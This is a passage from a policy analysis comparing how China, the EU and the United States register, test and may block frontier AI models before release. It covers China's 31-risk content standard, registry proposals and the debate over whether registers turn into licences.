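All of these plans need officials who can evaluate frontier models, and the government has few. Axios cites an estimate that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, needs $84 million a year for the work the administration has given it. Its operating budget is $15 million. A staff shortage would delay releases under a licensing law, even for harmless models, and would let dangerous models through if the government had only the power to block releases.

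The table compares the systems in force with the two American bills that set out a full procedure for blocking a model.

| System | Who tests? | When? | Who may say no? | What appeal exists? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: large-model filing | The company, then the CAC or its contractors | Before public launch | The CAC, by withholding acceptance | No formal refusal to appeal; the company adjusts the model and tries again |
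| EU: high-risk systems | Usually the provider; sometimes a notified body for biometrics | Before sale | A notified body, where one is needed; national authorities after release | Appeal procedure for certificates; national courts |
| EU: models with systemic risk | The provider; the Commission may run its own evaluation | No official test required before release | The Commission, usually after release | EU courts |
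| US: practice in mid-2026 | Government agencies, by agreement | Before broad launch | Nobody formally, but the Commerce Department can impose export controls | No published procedure for the voluntary reviews |
| US: Romney bill (expired) | The developer, using a government-designed test | Before release | The new Commerce Department office | Second review; Secretary of Commerce |
| US: FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | Licensed auditors, for the largest developers | Continuously | The Secretary of Commerce, in an emergency | Hearing, then federal courts |

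## What is each system for, and is China's a model or a warning?

China's filing system mainly controls what online services show and tell people, though local governments also use it to attract AI companies. EU legislators want safe products, protection for fundamental rights and a single market. The American bills aim to prevent mass-casualty disasters and protect national security. Even so, China comes up often in the American debate, where both sides read more into its case than it can support. Opponents of pre-release review treat China as a warning, while supporters point to its thriving AI industry as evidence that review does little harm.

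### The official aims

Chinese regulators had a political purpose from the start. In the 2021 guidelines that announced the filing system, quoted by Pi and colleagues, they promised to "severely punish" illegal algorithmic activity they found through it. The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms require companies to uphold "mainstream" values. Under Article 4 of the 2023 measures, generative AI providers must uphold "core socialist values", and their services must not produce content that incites people to subvert the state or overthrow the socialist system.

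The 2025 national standard turns these phrases into something a company can test. It lists 31 risks in five groups, according to *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

| Group | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion or separatism, harming the national image, promoting terrorism, pornography | 50 |
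| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, gender, age, health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy, harm to physical or mental health | 20 |
| Unreliability in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers about medicine or finance | 20 |

A company needs at least 2,000 test questions in all, and at least 90 percent of the answers sampled must be free of every listed risk. It also needs a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly. The company must prepare another 500 or more questions that the model should not refuse, including some about China's political system and history. These are meant to keep a chatbot from passing by avoiding politics altogether.

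Under the written rules, a model could pass while giving a prohibited answer to one question in ten. Officials who test the model themselves probably tolerate fewer subversive answers than that.

Some local governments want more filings, even though the CAC has been struggling to keep up with the ones it gets. According to Pi and colleagues, several link subsidies to successful registrations, and Shenzhen offers companies up to 1 million yuan (about $143,000) for each registered algorithm.

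Under Article 1, the EU AI Act is meant to improve the internal market and increase the use of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, while protecting health, safety, fundamental rights, democracy and the environment. Recital 131 gives the database a narrower purpose, which is to help the Commission and national authorities with their work and to show the public more about high-risk systems. Most public entries will include the system's instructions for use, which makes the database more useful than Convergence Analysis expected. The research group, which compared the three jurisdictions in 2024, thought it would serve mainly as a contact directory.

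American legislators have concentrated on rarer and larger harms. The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk by deaths, serious injuries and damage, and would put an Under Secretary for AI Security in charge of its register. State legislators have a similar focus. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 report from the Washington think tank CSIS, examined six state bills. All six cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and serious crimes that a model commits with little human control. Most also cover loss of control over the AI itself. The EU's code of practice for the most capable models adds large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights, which the American bills leave out.

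The aims overlap in places. China's 2022 rules forbid platforms from using what they know about customers to charge them unreasonably different prices. They also require companies that assign work by algorithm, such as food-delivery platforms, to protect workers' pay and rest. Annex III of the EU AI Act covers software that allocates tasks to workers or monitors them, but not ordinary online pricing, so China's rules are broader on pricing. In the Lawfare article *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) list China's worker protections as already in force and find no federal equivalent in the United States.

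CSET noted that some of the concerns in the Chinese standard's 2024 predecessor, such as bias, personal data and copyright, are familiar internationally. But the same concern can be tested in different ways. To test for bias, Chinese companies check whether a chatbot produces discriminatory statements about women, for example, while European rules on hiring software cover whether it treats women's applications unfairly. Such software probably doesn't need a filing in China.

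### Does China test for dangerous capabilities?

The list of 31 risks doesn't mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control. Some dangerous answers would still count as failures. Instructions for making a nerve agent, for instance, might come under terrorism, national security or the catch-all category of content that other laws prohibit. But the tests cover only what a model says, so they don't measure whether it can break into a computer network on its own.

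In *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built*, Hogue-Spears also says the current assessment covers content, and argues that Beijing could easily extend it to capabilities. Officials would need new standards for judging capabilities, but no new legal theory. They could then require companies to disclose advanced cyber abilities in the existing filing and to report more when they retrain a model.

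Chinese policymakers are thinking about these dangers. In September 2025 two bodies under the CAC released the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which Sheehan and Singer (2025) analysed for the Carnegie Endowment in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*. The framework covers terrorists' use of AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and it recommends keeping sensitive material on these weapons out of training data. For loss of control, it suggests "circuit breakers" that would let people stop a system in an emergency. But the framework isn't binding. Sheehan and Singer conclude that control of political content has been the main reason for the binding rules, and that China was behind the United States in evaluating frontier risks.

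More recent statements are consistent with this. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, listed six AI risks in the CAC's journal in September 2026 (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). He put threats to political and ideological security first, but also cited Anthropic's Mythos as a sign of a leap in cyber capabilities. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, a state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. The think tank also found that most of the coding models it tested had inadequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

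The Chinese register closest to these concerns is run by another ministry and covers exports. Since 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) has required companies to register before exporting any of 40 listed technologies, 23 of them in AI. Exporting includes licensing a technology to a foreign user or selling control of the company that owns it to a foreign company. The exporter must state the recipient, destination, intended use and expected price.

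The ministry plans to ban exports of AI that generates malicious code and to restrict exports of AI that helps find software vulnerabilities. Its spokesperson said the aim was to prevent attacks on critical infrastructure and keep AI under human control (CCTV News, 2026). But the ministry also plans to give near-automatic permission to companies that release AI technology as open source, and to exempt technology that is already public. The near-automatic permission is a large concession to China's AI industry, because open release is the hardest kind of export to reverse. The rule also would not cover a Chinese company that offers the same capability to users in China.

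### The case for a Western register

The best-known American proposal, *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023), addressed governments' reliance on what AI companies chose to tell them, and had little to do with content. Officials couldn't say who was training the most powerful models, let alone judge whether they were safe.

They proposed that developers of models slightly more capable than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, should confidentially give the government a description of each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. The developer would keep the model itself. Deploying or using an unregistered model would become illegal, so customers would have a reason to ask for proof of registration. Most developers would comply, and officials could then look more closely at those who didn't.

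China already has a version of this customer check. Pi and colleagues report that some Chinese app stores now require an algorithm registration number before they list a new app. In the EU, only public authorities must make sure a high-risk system is in the database before they use it.

Hadfield and colleagues presented registration as a simple first step, which licensing might later follow for particular uses, such as running the power grid. But registration alone would have had some force, because a developer that gave deceptive or inadequate information could lose its registration, making its model illegal to use. Much would depend on how officials interpreted "inadequate".

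Hadfield and three other researchers developed the idea further in *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), which treats a register as the base for other rules. Officials can't enforce a safety standard, investigate an incident or design a sensible new law if they don't know which models exist. Running the register would also force the government to hire people who understand AI. McKernon and colleagues wanted developers to register models before deployment and review their entries twice a year, or face fines based on turnover. They advised against including licensing or mandatory safety standards because methods for testing AI were still immature.

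They insist that the register is not a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but they also list what it could make possible, including licensing, compulsory off-switches and limits on who may use the most powerful models. Their precedents show that registers are normal in risky industries, but also that they often come with powers to refuse permission. The US Food and Drug Administration keeps registers of drugs and medical devices, and also decides whether many of them may be sold. The EU's REACH system requires companies to register chemicals that they make or import in quantities above one tonne a year, and the most worrying substances need special authorisation. American laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens face inspections and background checks as well as registration.

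No Western government has adopted the whole proposal. President Biden's October 2023 executive order required developers to notify the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations and share their safety test results, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. The EU's notification duty is now the nearest equivalent. American states have mostly chosen to require publication instead. Laws in California, New York and Illinois require the largest developers to publish a safety framework, which explains how they assess and reduce severe risks.

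CSIS compared the six state bills with the EU's code of practice, international commitments by AI companies and a proposal from Anthropic. It found that they agreed on four measures: developers should have a safety framework, publish it, assess their models' risks and reduce those risks. Registration isn't one of the four, and the comparison didn't include China.

The agreement is also weaker evidence than it might seem, because many of the same companies, campaigners and academics influenced several of the texts. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for example, campaigned for an unsuccessful California bill and then helped lead work on the EU code. CSIS itself regards the shared measures as a minimum. The public learns more from publication than it would from a confidential register, but publication gives officials no list of developers, so they could easily overlook a company that published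 nothing.

### Do registers turn into licences?

The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, sees China as a warning of where government oversight of AI models leads. Loesel wrote *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (2026) for the institute in May, when the White House was considering government review of new models. Loesel describes a light filing requirement that turned into licensing once Chinese regulators began withholding approval from models they disliked.

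Loesel argues that the same could happen in America because a government that can block a company's revenue can demand concessions. Officials might first ask for proof that a model won't help build cyberweapons, and a later administration might ask why the model disagrees with federal policy. Loesel prefers voluntary testing by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Loesel's account of China is broadly right, but officials there had unusual freedom to tighten the procedure because the rules left key terms undefined and a company whose application stalls has no formal refusal to contest. Officials had also wanted to control online content since before the first filing, so the registry did not start as a neutral list that was later misused.

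The EU database lacks these features. Officials can't refuse an entry because they dislike a system, and they would need new legislation to get that power. So far, legislators have instead used their 2026 amendments to remove information from some entries and postpone most of the high-risk rules.

American experience doesn't fit the theory well either. Biden's notification duty lasted about fifteen months and ended without becoming a licence. The release reviews of 2026 began without a register, since the Commerce Department could use export controls against Anthropic and the government could simply ask OpenAI to wait. Refusing to create a register therefore gives a country little protection from this kind of pressure.

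Those events support Loesel's worry about leverage but weaken the case for the proposed remedy, because OpenAI cooperated voluntarily and so had less protection than a licence applicant normally would.

Registration can lead to licensing, and officials sometimes plan it that way. China's export register is a stopgap until the revised export catalogue takes effect. Companies will then need permission to export the restricted technologies and won't be able to export the banned ones.

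The FRONTIER Act's register would start much further from licensing, but its July text would already forbid large developers to operate without a current statement on file. If Congress later let officials reject a statement over doubts about a model, the filing requirement would become a licensing requirement. An explicit duty to accept every complete statement would make it harder for Congress to make that change without being noticed.

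### Does Chinese progress show that review is cheap?

Graylin and Rosenwasser draw the opposite lesson from China. They point out that China has required security assessments and filings for years, and that more than 700 large models had completed the process by the end of 2025. Chinese developers advanced rapidly over the same period. On OpenRouter, a service that connects software to many models, Chinese open-weight models went from less than 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to a majority in 2026. Many people in Washington nevertheless believe that regulating American AI would hand the lead to an unregulated Chinese industry.

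This is good evidence against the claim that pre-release review must destroy an AI industry. It doesn't show that review did no harm, because nobody knows how fast Chinese companies would have moved without it. Subsidies, engineering talent and domestic competition may have outweighed the delays. American restrictions on chip exports make the comparison even harder, because they limited Chinese developers' computing power but also pushed them to use it more efficiently.

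The OpenRouter figures are particularly weak evidence about the burden of filing. China doesn't require filing for models used only in-house, so a laboratory can train its next model while officials are still testing the last one. A model's popularity with foreign programmers also doesn't depend on how quickly Chinese consumers can use it. The total of 700 is limited evidence too, because it leaves out companies that gave up or never applied.

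Hogue-Spears argues that published requirements can even help companies that prepare move faster. Baidu opened its Ernie Bot chatbot to the public on 31 August 2023, 16 days after the generative AI measures took effect. But Baidu had unveiled the chatbot in March, so the 16 days don't measure how long it waited. Baidu is also one of China's largest technology companies and could afford the lawyers and test questions.

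CSET doubts that China can enforce the stricter parts of its safety standard when companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly. If officials overlook some requirements, other countries can learn little from China's progress about how burdensome a strictly enforced version would be.

Graylin and Rosenwasser are less careful about Europe. They take its shortage of frontier AI companies as a sign of the dangers of over-regulation, made worse by limited venture capital. But the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025, when Europe was already behind. Other European rules may have contributed, but Europe's lag alone can't show how much, just as China's success can't show that its reviews were harmless.

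The waiting time is better evidence. Qian estimates that approval takes two to five months, a long delay in an industry where a model can be out of date within a year. A large company can earn money from its other products while it waits, but a start-up may have nothing else to sell.
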